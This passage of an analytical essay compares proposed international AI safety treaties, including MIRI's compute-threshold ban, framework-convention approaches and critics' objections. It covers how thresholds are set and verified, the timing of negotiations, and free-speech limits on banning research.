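3. Under Article III, the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, lowers the threshold immediately because waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts thirty days.
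4. Also under Article III, the Executive Council looks for consensus for 24 hours and then votes. A majority of those present and voting can keep the new threshold. The quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough.
5. Under Article IV, every party must now prevent runs above the new threshold, including parties that voted against it.

Article IV of the paper's draft allows runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors should refuse a run that relies on a new method. Someone might still discover the method in a smaller run. Article III lets the Director-General lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ FLOP for thirty days, but both the United States and China must approve the change for it to last longer. Either could perhaps stop it sooner, since each can veto the technical staff's decisions. If either refuses, the threshold returns to 10²⁴ FLOP.

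Deadlock favours whichever government wants looser limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods divide the computation needed for a given level of ability by three every year. If that continued, after two years of deadlock the largest permitted training run could achieve what would have taken nine times as much computation at the start, although nobody had voted to relax the limits. The ban on research is meant to slow this, but a government that hoped to benefit from new methods might enforce it weakly.

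Under the website draft, no single government could cause such a deadlock. A government could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. A great power angry enough to leave would probably refuse. The majority rule therefore works only if the United States and China are willing to lose some votes.

The draft also makes a narrow exemption harder to pass than a general relaxation. Exempting one activity, such as medical AI, from the ban requires a two-thirds vote of the council, whereas raising the threshold for everyone seems to require only a simple majority. The drafters may not have intended this.

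Lowering the threshold would not be enough by itself. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone may run unmonitored, need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. With the new method, they could do the equivalent in about 100 days. To restore the old margin, the Director-General would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters to about two chips, which Article III also allows. But Scher and colleagues expect that registering all the clusters of sixteen would take until the second year, and that registering every chip would never be possible. Inspectors might therefore need years to enforce a limit that the Director-General could set in a day. In the United States, the new threshold would probably also have to pass into national law, as the ozone decisions did.

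The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave lowering the threshold to the safety institutes, which might act quickly if they agreed. Under a framework convention, how this happened would depend on the protocol, which could copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. Belfield would instead raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few of the largest models, because his regulators are looking for training runs to examine, while MIRI's are trying to prevent them.

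### A strong treaty at once, or a framework first

Scher and colleagues want strict limits early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it, as well as everyone who trains such models, which would be much more intrusive. The researchers also expect a later treaty to be harder to verify, because chips keep spreading and governments may start building secret data centres.

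The case for a framework convention is that governments can accept precise duties where they agree and looser ones where they don't, or where the technology is unsettled. An institution could also gain experience before it had to enforce a cap. Nuclear inspections developed roughly this way. The IAEA opened in 1957, and when governments wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty a decade later, they could give inspections to an agency that already had staff and rules. MIRI's drafts, by contrast, would create an agency and give it sweeping powers at the same time.

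A framework may be too slow. Even the ozone agreements, among the fastest examples, took almost four years from the convention to the protocol's entry into force. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the computation needed to train a given model would fall more than sixtyfold in that time. Each protocol may also need its own ratifications, and a similar proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others lists nine possible protocols. Villalobos and Maas suggest timetables, which might help, but the pandemic talks fell behind schedule despite having them.

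A strong treaty avoids those later rounds, but governments might need just as long to agree on it. Some researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review think that rivalry between states and the work of ratification rule out any new AI treaty in the near future, and would rather strengthen existing bodies and voluntary standards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their agreement.

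The MIRI paper includes a scenario with six stages. American and Chinese leaders first make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and tell each other about large training runs in advance. They lead negotiations on binding limits in the third stage, and the full agreement takes effect in the fourth. The paper presents this as one possible path, not a recommendation. The website draft advises against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

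With the stages included, the two approaches would start in much the same way. If governments stopped halfway, supporters of a framework could still point to an institution and some useful duties. But MIRI would consider an agreement that stopped at notifications a failure, because developers could still build superintelligence.

A framework seems the better choice for incident reports, since governments can improve the reporting rules as they learn. They cannot wait as long with a cap, because its number goes out of date quickly. Governments that wanted both could negotiate the convention alongside a first protocol on training, and let either enter into force without the other. Otherwise one unfinished text could hold up the other, as in the pandemic talks.

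### Whether AI safety treaties are misconceived

In a Lawfare article, McBride and Thierer argue that governments should not pursue such treaties at all. They expect rivals to cheat and verification to fail, and they do not want the United States to lose its lead.

The best reply is in MIRI's paper, which also assumes that the parties will distrust each other. Its method relies on how long a forbidden training run takes. At full speed, 10,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, but a site that size uses a lot of power and satellites can usually spot it. A hundred chips are much easier to hide but would need almost four months, which gives intelligence agencies and whistleblowers more time to expose the run. Inspectors would see training code on site and could not take data or storage devices away. This works fairly well for the largest training runs, but less well as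 methods improve and smaller clusters become dangerous.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead and might leak secrets. But they estimate that the lead is only around six months, the time the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would be reason enough to give it up. Better inspections would not persuade someone who considers that risk negligible, because the dispute is more about how dangerous AI is than about treaties.

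McBride and Thierer's concern about free speech is harder for MIRI to answer because its drafts would ban some research. American law has restricted nuclear information since 1946, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the law may restrict secrets that a private citizen works out independently. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before it reached the Court. A ban on publishing training methods might force a ruling. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty largely avoids this problem because it regulates the development of large models and does not ban research.
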